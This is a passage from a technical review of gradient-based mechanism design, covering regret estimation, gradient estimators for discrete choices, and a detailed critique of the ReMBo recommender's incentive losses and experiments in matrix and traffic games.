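Even with the shortcut, the designer must find $d^*$ again after every update. This is manageable in an auction, where a lie is a short list of numbers. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used 25 steps of gradient ascent to improve the lies before each of up to 400,000 updates. In a dynamic game, finding a best deviation is a complete reinforcement learning problem. With ten drivers and three possible destinations, a single type profile needs 30 best responses, one for each driver and report. If each update took an hour, 400,000 updates would take more than 45 years. Guresti and colleagues call this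 impractical and use learned critics instead. For auctions, *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020) replaces the repeated search with a second network, called the misreporter here, which learns to predict the best lie for any profile of valuations.

### Searches that stop too early

The gain from any deviation that a search finds is a lower bound on the largest gain a player could get by deviating. A search that stops early therefore makes a mechanism look closer to incentive compatible than it is. Averaging over more players or type profiles does not remove this error.

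*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in trained auction networks. One test used ALGnet, the network from *Auction learning as a two-player game*, with three bidders and ten items worth between 0 and 1 each. Gradient ascent from 300 random lies found an average gain from lying of 0.00014 after 100 steps and 0.00467 after 2,000. ALGnet's original test used 300 steps and found 0.00156, less than a bidder could gain by lying about a single item. For another network, RegretFormer, the original test found a gain of 0.00517, and a better search found 0.366.

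These tests took place after training. An incomplete search during training also affects the gradient and can even reverse it. Suppose one lie gains a player $0.2+x$ and another gains $0.8-x$, where $x$ is a parameter of the mechanism. At $x=0.1$ the second lie gains more, so the designer should raise $x$ to make it less profitable. If the search finds only the first lie, gradient descent lowers $x$ instead. When $x$ reaches 0, the measured gain has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, while the true gain has risen from 0.7 to 0.8.

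A search can also get close to the best deviation and still give a poor gradient. For example, if the gain from deviation $d$ is $g(\phi,d)=\phi d-d^2/2$ and $\phi=0.5$, the best deviation is $d=0.5$, which gains 0.125, and the correct slope with respect to $\phi$ is 0.5. A search that stops at $d=0.4$ finds a gain of 0.12, which is only 4% too low, but a slope of 0.4, which is 20% too low. This happens because the gain is almost flat in $d$ near a smooth maximum, but its slope with respect to $\phi$ usually still varies with $d$.

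Researchers who train image classifiers to withstand deliberately altered images face the same problem, because they minimize an error that an attacker tries to maximize. They usually justify their gradients by Danskin's theorem, a close relative of the envelope theorem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search for the worst attack is inexact, but reports that training works well against the kind of attack it used. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a search that falls far short of the maximum can give a misleading gradient. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that if the search finds only a local maximum, the theorem still applies to an attacker limited to the region around it. Similarly, training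 a mechanism reduces the gain from the lies the search can find, but a designer who later tests the mechanism with the same search is likely to miss other lies.

### Ties between deviations

When two deviations are equally good, the maximum can have a kink, where it has no gradient. In Chicken, a fee above 1 removes the risk-averse player's reason to lie, but it gives a risk-taking player 2 a gain of $f-1$ from posing as risk-averse. If the two types are equally likely, player 2's average gain is $\tfrac12|1-f|$. The slope is −½ below the ideal fee of 1 and +½ above it, so its size doesn't shrink as the fee approaches 1. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 could therefore jump between 0.9 and 1.1 forever. Reducing the step size over time fixes this particular problem.

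Kinks occupy a tiny part of the parameter space, but training tends to lead to them. A designer who keeps reducing the gain from the best lie will often reach a point where another lie, or reporting truthfully, is just as good for the agent.

With several parameters, a step against the gradient of one best lie can increase the largest gain from lying. Suppose two lies gain $x+2y$ and $x-2y$, which tie at $y=0$. The first lie's gradient is $(1,2)$, so a step of size $\eta$ against it reduces $x$ by $\eta$ and $y$ by $2\eta$. The gain from the first lie falls by $5\eta$, but the gain from the second rises by $3\eta$, so the maximum rises however small the step. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample of this kind to a corollary in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Danskin's theorem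 says that at a tie, the slope of the maximum in any direction is the largest of the tied gains' slopes in that direction. A step that lowers the maximum must therefore lower all the tied gains together. Latorre and colleagues' method for choosing such steps improved robustness faster early in training, but the standard method still gave better results for one common type of network.

Another remedy is to replace the maximum over $K$ deviations with a smooth function,

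$$t\,\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g_k/t},$$

where $t$ is called the temperature. Its gradient is an average of the deviations' gradients that gives more weight to the better ones. At the tie above, the average is $(1,0)$, and a step against it lowers both gains. The designer has to evaluate every deviation, however, and the formula can overstate the gain by up to $t\ln K$. With ten options and a temperature of 0.1, that is 0.23.

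A tie causes more trouble if the objective depends on which option wins. In *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions* (2019), a bidder learns a bidding strategy while the seller sets the reserve price that maximizes revenue from those bids. At one point during the optimization, reserve prices of 0.18 and 0.58 were equally good for the seller. A tiny change in the bids could make the seller switch from one to the other, which would barely change the seller's revenue but would make the bidder's payoff jump.

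### Discrete choices and the posted price

A deterministic recommender computes a score for each action and recommends the one with the highest score. At almost all parameter values, a small enough change in the parameters leaves every recommendation unchanged, so the derivative of the payoffs is zero. At certain thresholds, a recommendation changes and the payoffs jump. Gradient descent has no useful gradient to follow in either case.

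The problem already appears when a seller posts a price $p$ and a buyer accepts if their value $v$ is at least $p$. If $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, expected revenue is

$$R(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[p\,\mathbf 1\{v\ge p\}\big]=p(1-p),$$

where $\mathbf 1\{v\ge p\}$ is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. The slope is $1-2p$ and the best price is ½.

Now suppose the seller samples buyers, differentiates the revenue from each and averages the results. The derivative is 1 for a buyer with $v>p$, who pays the price, and 0 for a buyer with $v<p$, who pays nothing. The average is therefore the share of buyers who accept, $1-p$, instead of the derivative of expected revenue, $1-2p$. Since $1-p$ is positive at every price below 1, gradient ascent raises the price to 1, where revenue is zero.

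The missing $-p$ comes from buyers who stop buying when the price rises. With 1,000 buyers and a price of 0.50, about 500 buy. If the seller raises the price to 0.51, about 490 of them pay 0.01 more, which brings in 4.90. The other ten stop buying, which costs the seller 5.00. The derivative of each buyer's payment omits this loss because a randomly drawn value almost never equals the price exactly. More samples do not help, since the average of these derivatives differs from the derivative of the average payment.

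*Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler, 2023) describes how differentiation fails in auctions where winners pay what they bid. The derivative of a bidder's payoff with respect to their bid is 0 if the bid loses and −1 if it wins, since a slightly lower bid would also have won. Bidders who train on these derivatives soon bid 0.

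The seller can fix the gradient by replacing the sharp threshold with a sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that the buyer accepts to the degree $\sigma((v-p)/t)$. Each sampled buyer now contributes

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{v-p}{t}\Big)-\frac{p}{t}\,\sigma'\Big(\frac{v-p}{t}\Big),$$

where the second term represents the sales lost at the threshold. Averaged over buyers, the expression is

$$\int_0^1\sigma\Big(\frac{v-p}{t}\Big)dv\;-\;p\Big[\sigma\Big(\frac{1-p}{t}\Big)-\sigma\Big(\frac{-p}{t}\Big)\Big].$$

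As $t$ shrinks, the integral approaches $1-p$ and the bracket approaches 1 for any price strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope approaches its correct value, $1-2p$. But the variance grows roughly as $p^2/(6t)$. The table shows both effects at $p=\tfrac12$, where the correct slope is 0.

| Threshold | Average slope | Variance per sampled buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid, $t=0.5$ | 0.27 | 0.02 |
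| Sigmoid, $t=0.1$ | 0.007 | 0.32 |
| Sigmoid, $t=0.01$ | 0.000 | 4.2 |
| Sigmoid, $t=0.001$ | 0.000 | 42 |

At a temperature of 0.5, gradient ascent ends at a price of about 0.83, which earns 0.14 instead of the maximum of 0.25. At 0.1, it ends at 0.503, which earns almost the full 0.25. At 0.01, most buyers contribute almost exactly 0 or 1 to the slope estimate, while the few whose values are very close to the price contribute as little as −12. The average is right, but it depends on those few buyers. To estimate the slope to within a standard error of 0.01, the seller needs about 3,200 buyers at a temperature of 0.1 and about 42,000 at 0.01.

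### Several local optima

Even a correct gradient leads only to a local optimum. This limitation comes from how designers represent mechanisms, not from the incentive constraints themselves. For a small one-shot game, the designer can use a linear program, in which every local optimum is global. Neural networks, deterministic advice and policies that act over many steps make larger problems manageable, but they don't guarantee that a local optimum is global.

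The two-driver routing example shows how this happens. Both drivers are going to the market. The motorway takes 20 minutes for one car and 40 for two, and the back road always takes 30. Suppose the app picks each driver's road independently and sends them to the motorway with probabilities $x$ and $y$. The expected total is

$$60-10x-10y+40xy$$

minutes. Sending either driver to the motorway and the other to the back road takes 50 minutes in total. Halfway between these two solutions, with $x=y=\tfrac12$, the total is 60. If the app starts there and treats the drivers identically, gradient descent takes it to $x=y=\tfrac14$, where the gradient is zero and the total is 57.5. It needs some difference between the drivers, such as random noise, to get any further. A single coin toss that decides both roads at once would avoid the problem.

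Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) report in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* that gradient methods for designing incentives easily get stuck in bad local minima when they solve one problem at a time. They suggest that training one large network on many different problems helps avoid some of these minima. Curry and colleagues say that gradient descent works very well for learned mechanisms in practice, even though theory suggests it should not. This is encouraging evidence about the auctions researchers have tried, but designers still can't tell from it whether a new mechanism is close to the best one.

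### What the remedies cost

Designers have four main ways to get a gradient through a discrete choice.

| Method | How it works | Bias | Variance | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax relaxation | Replaces the choice with a weighted mixture | Usually shrinks with the temperature | Grows as the temperature falls | Cheap, but needs payoffs with a derivative |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Makes a real choice but uses the mixture's slope | Can remain at any temperature | Grows as the temperature falls | Much the same as softmax |
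| Score function (REINFORCE) | Randomizes the choice and favors what paid well | None for the randomized policy | High, and grows as the randomness shrinks | Needs only simulated payoffs, but many of them |
| Learned critic | Differentiates a fitted model of the payoff | Depends on the model's errors | Low once the model is fitted | Must train the model and keep it up to date |

**Softmax relaxation** extends the sigmoid to more than two options. If option $k$ has score $\ell_k$, its weight in the mixture is

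$$y_k=\frac{e^{\ell_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/t}}.$$

Kohring and colleagues used smoothing to divide an item among bidders according to their bids. Under fairly mild conditions, the error in a bidder's expected payoff is at most proportional to the temperature, so an equilibrium of the smoothed auction is also an approximate equilibrium of the real one. In their tests, temperatures just below 0.01 worked best. But the resulting mixture may not be a possible outcome. For example, a driver cannot take 73% of the motorway and 27% of the back road, and a simulator built for whole cars may not accept such an input.

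**The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator** avoids this by treating the forward and backward passes differently. Guresti and colleagues take it from a 2017 paper by Jang, Gu and Poole. In the forward pass, which computes the payoffs, the program adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's score and picks the option with the highest total. This chooses each option with its softmax probability at a temperature of 1. The simulator or critic receives a single choice, written as a vector with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. In the backward pass, the program computes the gradient as if the forward pass had used the softmax mixture given by the same noisy scores.

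Suppose the noisy scores are 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road, and the temperature is 1. The forward pass sends the driver to the motorway. The mixture would have been 73% motorway and 27% back road, and raising the motorway's score would shift it at a rate of $0.73\times0.27\approx0.20$. If the payoff changes by −20 per unit of motorway and −30 per unit of back road, the gradient for the motorway's score is $0.20\times(-20+30)\approx2$. Gradient ascent therefore makes the motorway more likely, which is correct because the motorway reduces the payoff less.

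The bias arises because the slope of a payoff at one choice need not match the difference in payoff between two choices. Let $z$ be 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road, and let $F(z)$ be the payoff. The correct gradient is proportional to $F(1)-F(0)$. At low temperatures, the estimator's average is proportional to the mean of the slopes at the two ends, $\tfrac12[F'(0)+F'(1)]$. For $F(z)=z$, the difference and the mean slope are both 1. The function $z^3$ gives the same payoffs at 0 and 1, but its mean slope is 1.5, so the estimated gradient is 50% too large. A function that bends more sharply between the two choices can give the estimate the wrong sign. In the posted-price example, revenue is linear in whether a sale takes place, so this bias does not arise.

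**The score-function gradient**, which reinforcement learning calls REINFORCE, is a policy-gradient method and needs no derivative of the payoff. If the policy $\pi_\phi$ chooses action $a$ at random and the payoff is $F(a)$, then

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[F(a)]=\mathbb{E}\big[F(a)\,\nabla_\phi\ln\pi_\phi(a)\big].$$

The identity holds because the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm.

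To use the score-function estimator, the seller could draw prices from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Each sale or refusal then gives an estimate of $F\,(p-\mu)/s^2$, where $F$ is the revenue. The estimate has the correct average, $1-2\mu$, but with $\mu=0.5$ and $s=0.1$ its variance is about 11, compared with 0.32 for the sigmoid at a temperature of 0.1. Subtracting the average revenue of 0.25 from $F$ reduces the variance to about 6 without changing the mean. Making $s$ ten times smaller makes the variance a hundred times larger, which is a serious drawback for a recommender that must end up deterministic, as ReMBo does.

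Kohring and colleagues compared softmax smoothing with REINFORCE and with evolution strategies, which add random noise to the network's weights and follow the changes that improve the payoff. In a single-item auction where bidders paid their own bids, the learned bids were 0.005 from the exact equilibrium with smoothing, 0.011 with evolution strategies and 0.021 with REINFORCE. With eight items sold separately, the distances were 0.036, 0.104 and 0.187, in the same order. Smoothing and REINFORCE took about the same time per step, while evolution strategies took about 17 times as long. Smoothing had the advantage of using the auction's rules directly, which a designer with only a simulator cannot do.

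**A learned critic** is a differentiable model that predicts the payoff. In the posted-price example, it could be an estimate of the demand curve $D(p)$, the share of buyers who accept each price. The seller then differentiates $p\,D(p)$, which accounts for the sales lost when the price rises. *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions* (Feng, Lahaie et al., 2020) uses this approach as part of a method for setting minimum bids in online advertising. A simpler method is to try a slightly higher and a slightly lower price and compare the revenue. This gives an unbiased estimate of the slope between the two prices, but halving the gap quadruples the bound on the variance. A demand curve fitted to past data adds no new sampling noise, but it may be wrong. In the paper, a simple logistic curve was good enough for simulated buyers with uniform values, but data from Google's ad exchange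 required a neural network.

A critic can predict payoffs well and still have the wrong slope. If the true demand curve is $1-p$ and the critic learns $1-p+0.01\sin(100p)$, its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −2 and 0 when it should always be −1. With discrete actions, the data contain only real choices, so they don't determine the critic's output between those choices. The straight-through estimator relies on the critic's slopes there, so this problem affects ReMBo, which combines a critic with that estimator.

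An incomplete search for deviations always underestimates the gain from cheating, but a critic with random errors tends to overestimate it, because the highest estimate often belongs to a deviation the critic overrates. If ten deviations all have zero gain and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best deviation will appear to gain about 1.5 on average. The critic must also keep learning as the mechanism changes, since its predictions depend on how the other players act under the current rules.

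## Training a recommender with two levels of reinforcement learning

ReMBo trains the mechanism and the players' deviations at the same time, rather than running reinforcement learning to completion for every possible lie before each update. The mechanism learns to give advice that raises welfare, while critics at a second level learn what a player could get under the current advice by cheating or opting out. Because the mechanism keeps changing as the critics train, they always lag slightly behind it.

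### One pass through the training loop

The actor-critic version of ReMBo trains the following networks.

| Network | What it does |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{M}^n$ | Advises the players when all of them have reported |
| $\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}$ | Advises the others when player $i$ has opted out |
| $\pi_i'$ | Plays for player $i$ after opting out |
| $Q^n$ | Estimates total welfare when everyone follows the advice |
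| $V_i$ | Estimates player $i$'s payoff from honest, obedient play |
| $Q_i$ | Estimates player $i$'s payoff from any action now and the best responses afterwards |
| $Q_i^{n-1}$ and $Q_{-i}^{n-1}$ | Estimate the payoff of a player who opted out and the total payoff of the rest |

Each episode begins with a random type profile $\theta$ and a starting state. The program then repeats five steps until the episode ends.

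1. The players take the actions that $\mathcal{M}^n(\theta)$ recommends, except that the program sometimes substitutes random ones. It does this at least 80% of the time at first. The share falls to zero in the matrix games and to 15% in the traffic games.
2. The simulator returns the rewards and the next state. The program stores this transition in a replay buffer, which holds 20,000 transitions in the matrix games and a million in the traffic games.
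3. The program draws 16 or 32 stored transitions at random. It uses them to update the two critics for opting out, then the policies $\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}$ and $\pi_i'$.
4. It updates $Q^n$, $Q_i$ and $V_i$.
5. It updates $\mathcal{M}^n$ and $\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}$ to reduce a weighted sum of three losses, for low welfare, for cheating and for opting out.

All these tasks can share one buffer because the next state depends on the players' actions, whatever their reasons. If ten cars take certain roads, the traffic is the same whether the drivers obeyed the app, ignored it or chose at random. In the published pseudocode, no player lies or opts out during an episode, so the critics have to estimate the results of lying or opting out from honest play and random actions.

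Guresti and colleagues added their incentive losses to three existing methods for training teams. MA-TD3 trains an actor using critics that take everyone's actions as input, and it uses the lower of two critics' estimates to counter overestimation. VDN (value-decomposition networks) represents the team's value as a sum of one term per player, so the program can choose each player's best action separately. DQN-T gives each player a Q-network and the team's total reward.

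VDN and DQN-T have no separate actor. The mechanism recommends the actions with the highest $Q^n$, so the incentive losses have to change $Q^n$ itself. As a result, $Q^n$ reflects incentives as well as predicted welfare.

### The losses for cheating and opting out

The mechanism's loss has the same form as the penalized objective that it approximates:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\widehat{W}(\phi)+\lambda_1\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{IC}}+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{IR}},$$

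where $\widehat{W}$ is the estimated welfare. For a given type profile $\theta$, the loss for cheating is

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{IC}}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_{\theta_i'}\sum_{a_i}\Big[Q_i\big(s,a_i,\mathcal{M}^n_{-i}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-V_i\big(s,\mathcal{M}^n(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big]_+\Big],$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For every report $\theta_i'$ that player $i$ could submit, the mechanism works out what it would tell the others to do in state $s$. The critic $Q_i$ then estimates the player's payoff from each possible action against them. The loss adds up every amount by which such a payoff exceeds the payoff from honest, obedient play.

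With ten drivers, three destinations and three roads, using the critics $Q_i$ takes 90 evaluations of a small network per state instead of 30 complete training runs. This works because the Q-learning target contains a maximum over the player's next action, so repeated updates move $Q_i$ towards the value of a best response without training a best-responding policy to completion. After a small change to the mechanism, the old critic usually needs only a small correction.

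Guresti and colleagues gave the critics learning rates five to ten times as high as the mechanism's, which helps the critics keep up with changes in the mechanism. But the critics learn from targets computed by slowly changing copies of the networks. Each update moves a copy 1% of the way towards the current network, so it takes 69 updates to close half of any gap between them.

The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator lets the gradient pass through the recommended actions to the mechanism. Training can lower the loss by making other agents' response to a lie less favorable to the liar or by raising the payoff from honesty.

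The gain from cheating is defined as the gain from the best deviation, but the loss sums the gains from all profitable deviations. For the same set of gains, the sum is zero exactly when the maximum is zero. Using the sum also removes the kinks that occur when two profitable deviations tie. In the earlier example of two lies that gain $x+2y$ and $x-2y$, the gradient of the sum is $(2,0)$, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers both gains.

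However, the sum depends on the number of temptations as well as their size. Suppose one mechanism allows a single lie worth 5 and another allows six lies worth 1 each. The sums are 5 and 6, so training favors the first mechanism, even though a player can tell only one lie and could gain five times as much under that mechanism. The sum also tends to grow with the number of types and actions, so the same weight $\lambda_1$ can have different effects in different games.

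A sum is also more sensitive than a maximum to errors in the critics. In the earlier example of ten worthless deviations, the largest estimated gain averages about 1.5, while the sum of the positive estimated gains averages about 4.

The loss for opting out is

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{IR}}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_{a_i}\Big[Q_i^{n-1}\big(s,a_i,\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}(\theta_{-i}),\theta\big)-V_i\big(s,\mathcal{M}^n(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big]_+\Big].$$

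The definition allows one type's gain to cancel another's loss, but the positive part here prevents this. In the earlier example, where one type gains 10 and another loses 10, the training loss is at least 5 on average instead of zero, so training accounts for players who decide whether to join after learning their types.

Each policy for the remaining players, $\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}$, learns in step 3 to raise those players' welfare and in step 5 to lower the absent player's payoff. The pseudocode therefore produces a compromise between punishing the absent player and helping everyone else, although Guresti and colleagues describe the result as the harshest possible punishment.

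### What a lie is worth after the first step

Because ReMBo's advice covers the whole game, a lie affects the others' behavior until the end. The equations do not reflect this. The critic $Q_i$ learns from the target

$$y=r_i+\gamma\max_{a_i'}Q_i\big(s',a_i',\mathcal{M}^n_{-i}(\theta),\theta_i\big).$$

The other players' next actions come from the advice for the true type profile $\theta$. In the appendix, $\theta_{-i}$ replaces $\theta$, but neither version includes the false report. The false report appears only in $\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{IC}}$, where it determines what the others do in the current step. Under the equations as written, the others therefore return to the advice for the true types one step after the false report. The code may handle this differently, but the critic would then need the false report as an extra input.

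The omission can make the gain from lying look much too small. Suppose two risk-averse players play Chicken forever with $\gamma=0.99$, so that a payoff of 1 per round is worth 100 in total. The public recommender tells player 1 to dare and player 2 to yield, which gives player 2 a total of 100. If player 2 claims to be a risk-taker, player 1 yields in every round and player 2 can dare for a total of 300, a gain of 200. The equations count only 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 102, so the measured gain is 2. Yielding in the first round after the same lie would appear to gain 1, so the loss is 3.

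The equations count disobedience very differently from lying, because the maximum in the target lets a player disobey in every later round. Suppose that, whatever a risk-taker reports, the mechanism tells them to yield to an opponent who dares. By daring instead, the player would gain 1 per round, or 100 in total. The loss adds up the gains from four combinations of report and first action. The two that begin with daring gain 100 each, and the two that begin with yielding gain 99 each because the player can dare from the second round on, for a total of 398. Relative to the true gains, the loss in these two examples penalizes disobedience about 265 times as heavily as lying.

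This can change which mechanism training selects. With equally likely types and the true gains from cheating, any $\lambda_1$ above 3 favors the rule under which player 1 always dares, even against risk-takers. Guresti and colleagues used a weight of 50. With that weight and the equations as written, and leaving participation aside, the ordinary recommender scores $350-50\times0.75=312.5$ over an endless game. The rule under which player 1 always dares scores $275-50\times99.5=-4{,}700$, because a risk-averse player 1 would disobey when facing a risk-taker. Training would therefore choose the ordinary recommender, which has the higher welfare, but a risk-averse player 2 would still have a strong reason to lie.

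The omission would be harmless if the loss were zero in every state. The honest value $V_i(s)$ would then be at least the reward from one step of cheating plus the discounted honest value of the next state. Applying this inequality at each later step shows that a lasting lie gains nothing either. If one step of cheating can gain at most $\delta$, a lasting lie can gain at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the Chicken example, $\delta$ is 2 and the bound is 200, which is exactly what the liar gains. But the limit on one-step gains must also hold in states that only a liar would bring about, and these may be rare in the buffer.

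### Experiments on matrix games and traffic

Guresti and colleagues tested ReMBo on two repeated matrix games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, and on two kinds of traffic game. Each matrix game has two types of player. In Stag Hunt, a player who prefers stag gets 3 if both players hunt stag, 0 for hunting it alone and 1 for hunting rabbit. A player who prefers rabbit gets 2, 0 and 3 for the same outcomes.

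These games are small enough to calculate how much welfare should be lost by ensuring that players have no reason to lie or disobey. If the types in Stag Hunt are equally likely, the highest possible welfare averages 5.5 per round. Reaching it requires a player who prefers rabbit to sometimes join a stag hunt and accept 2 instead of 3, which that player would refuse to do. A recommender that suggests stag only when both players prefer it averages 5, and nobody gains by lying or disobeying. Requiring obedience also lowers welfare in Chicken, as the earlier calculation showed. A mechanism trained for incentives should therefore have somewhat lower welfare in both games than one trained for welfare alone.

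In the lane-changing game, drivers enter a two-lane road in groups, each with a private target, and have two chances to change lanes. A driver who reaches the right target gets 20, minus a penalty for delays. The delay depends on how many cars are on the same stretch of the lane or ahead in it, and on how many are changing lanes nearby. The same number of cars causes three times as much delay in lane 2. If the first five drivers all choose lane 1, the cars in the lane delay each of them by 1, while a driver who moved to an empty lane 2 would have a delay of only 0.6, not counting the delay from changing lanes. One version had 15 drivers entering five at a time, and the other had 30 entering ten at a time.

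Each of the two congestion games had ten drivers. In one, all drivers started from the same place, and each had one of three private destinations. In the other, routes crossed at an intersection, and each driver had a random starting point and destination. Some roads always had a delay of 1, while on others the delay equaled the fraction of drivers using them.

Guresti and colleagues compared each of the three training methods with and without the incentive losses.

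| Games | Welfare with the incentive losses | Gains from cheating and opting out |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken and Stag Hunt | Somewhat lower | Smaller, with the gain from cheating in Chicken reduced several times over |
| Lane changing | Higher in most cases, and usually reached sooner, but not with VDN | Smaller, although plain VDN slowly became competitive |
| Congestion | Mixed | Smaller in every case |

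They ran each method with five random seeds and plotted smoothed curves of the median and quartiles. They did not include a table of final values. With five runs, the quartiles are the second-lowest and second-highest results, so the error bars leave out the best and worst runs. A designer who trained a mechanism only once would have a one-in-five chance of getting the worst of five runs.

### Why incentive losses might raise welfare

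ReMBo's higher welfare in the lane-changing game is surprising because restricting a mechanism cannot raise the best welfare it can reach. Whenever ReMBo achieved higher welfare than its baseline, the baseline must have fallen short of its own best. The traffic games give drivers strong reasons to disobey a welfare-maximizing app. Suppose ten drivers choose between a road with a constant delay of 1 and a road whose delay equals the fraction of drivers using it. Sending five to each road minimizes the total delay, at 7.5, but a driver on the constant road could then cut their delay from 1 to 0.6 by switching. Drivers are willing to obey only if at most one of them gets the constant road, which raises the total delay to at least 9.1.

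Guresti and colleagues conjecture that ReMBo explores better because the shared buffer gradually fills with experience from learning to deviate, which ordinary training would rarely produce and which would help the mechanism find better advice. The published pseudocode does not fit this explanation well, because it stores transitions only when players follow the mechanism's advice or act at random, and never plays out an episode in which someone deviates. Unless the code collects more experience than the pseudocode shows, the buffers could differ only because the mechanisms give different advice.

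Another possible explanation is that the incentive losses give the mechanism more specific feedback. The team's total reward doesn't show which driver has a bad route. The loss for cheating contains each driver's own payoff and is positive for drivers who could do better, so training to reduce it directly pushes the mechanism to improve their routes. Running ReMBo with separate buffers would help show which explanation is right. Guresti and colleagues report no such experiment and say the effect needs further investigation.

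### Limits of the comparison

Guresti and colleagues did not train the baselines to prevent cheating or opting out, so the experiments don't show whether ReMBo does this better than other methods. They do show that penalizing the gains from cheating or opting out reduces those gains, which is a useful result because the gradients pass through several approximations.

The evidence is strongest in Chicken and Stag Hunt, where Guresti and colleagues calculated the gains from lying exactly by brute force. These figures do not depend on the critics, so the reduction in Chicken is real even if the critics underestimate those gains. For the traffic games, the main text mentions "standard RL techniques", and the appendix explains that the estimates came from the critics at the end of training. If those critics used the target described above, the tests would miss the same later gains from lying that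 training missed. The appendix also plots the critics' estimates for the two matrix games, so readers can compare them with the exact values. But those games have no changing state and only two players, so accurate estimates there are weak evidence that the critics are accurate for a road with 30 drivers.

A more relevant baseline would have been the mediator that Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev trained in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which acts on behalf of any players who agree to let it. The players have no private types to report, and they learn whether to accept while the mediator is also learning. Ivanov and colleagues wrote that training a mediator that only gives recommendations could be an interesting new direction. ReMBo trains such a mediator, but Guresti and colleagues only cite the earlier work and do not test against it.

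The two methods also set their penalties differently. In ReMBo, the designer chooses $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by hand. Guresti and colleagues used 50 in the matrix and lane-changing games. In the congestion games, they used 20 with MA-TD3 and 100 with VDN and DQN-T. Ivanov and colleagues instead gave each player a weight that adjusts during training:

$$\log\lambda_i\leftarrow\log\lambda_i-\eta\big[V_i(\text{joining})-V_i(\text{staying out})\big].$$

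The weight rises while staying out of the group yields a higher reward than joining it, and falls while joining yields more. A second set of weights discourages players outside the group from free-riding on its cooperation.

Ivanov and colleagues tested this on a public good game in which three players can each contribute one unit. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all three. If two players join a mediator that only maximizes the welfare of those who join, it will contribute on their behalf, so the third player gets 4/3 by staying out but only 1 by joining. Contributing only 75% of the time when two players have joined removes the third player's advantage from staying out. The trained mediator learned a probability of 77%. On a scale from 0 to 1, average rewards rose from 0.65 with the simpler mediator to 0.89 with the trained one. With ten players, they rose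 from 0.005 to 0.83.

Adjustable weights would create a new problem in ReMBo. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator can always satisfy its constraints by doing what the players would have done without it, but a public recommender in Chicken can't eliminate the gain from cheating, so a weight that rose until the gain reached zero would rise forever. The designer would have to choose an acceptable gain instead of a weight, which may be easier because "no driver should gain more than two minutes by cheating" is easier to interpret than a weight of 50. ReMBo's advice is also deterministic, so its solution to Chicken can't include a 75% chance of anything.

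*IQ-Flow* (2023), an earlier method by Guresti and others, changes a game's payoffs by adding rewards, which it learns using estimated action values. By the end of training on Chicken, Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gave a higher payoff than defecting whatever the other player did. In Chicken, yielding therefore became the better choice even against a player who yields. Comparing IQ-Flow with ReMBo could show how much welfare a designer loses by only giving advice, although both methods would need to use the same private types.

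Guresti and colleagues also did not compare ReMBo with any method that computes equilibria. The comparison would have been easy in the matrix games. Two players with two types each produce four type profiles, and the mechanism can recommend any of four action pairs for each profile, so there are only $4^4=256$ deterministic public rules when everyone takes part. A program could check them all and plot the best one next to the learned mechanisms.

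For larger games, exact benchmarks are much harder to obtain. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, compute advice for stochastic games that is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible while letting players gain at most $\delta$ by disobeying. Their mediator sends private advice at every step, and players have no private types. The running time is polynomial in

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon\delta(1-\gamma)}\Big)^{n+1}.$$

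With $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this quantity is $10^{12}$ for two players and $10^{44}$ for ten. It is much smaller if only a few players move at a time.

Gan and Majumdar also show that the best advice may depend on the history of the game. In one of their examples, two players can sustain cooperation forever because either would lose future rewards by defecting. Basing advice only on the current state, as ReMBo does, can therefore lower welfare. Finding the best advice of this kind is also intractable, so the restriction doesn't make the benchmark easier to compute. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) reports that finding the best equilibrium is generally prohibitive except by exhaustive search, even for a central planner who knows the whole game. The lack of an exact benchmark in the traffic games is therefore understandable,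 but a smaller version with two or three drivers could have shown how close ReMBo comes to the best mechanism.

### Related work in 2026

Güresti's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the ReMBo paper as under review in 2025. The two methods mentioned earlier for designers who don't know the players' payoffs appeared in 2026, and both have proven bounds.

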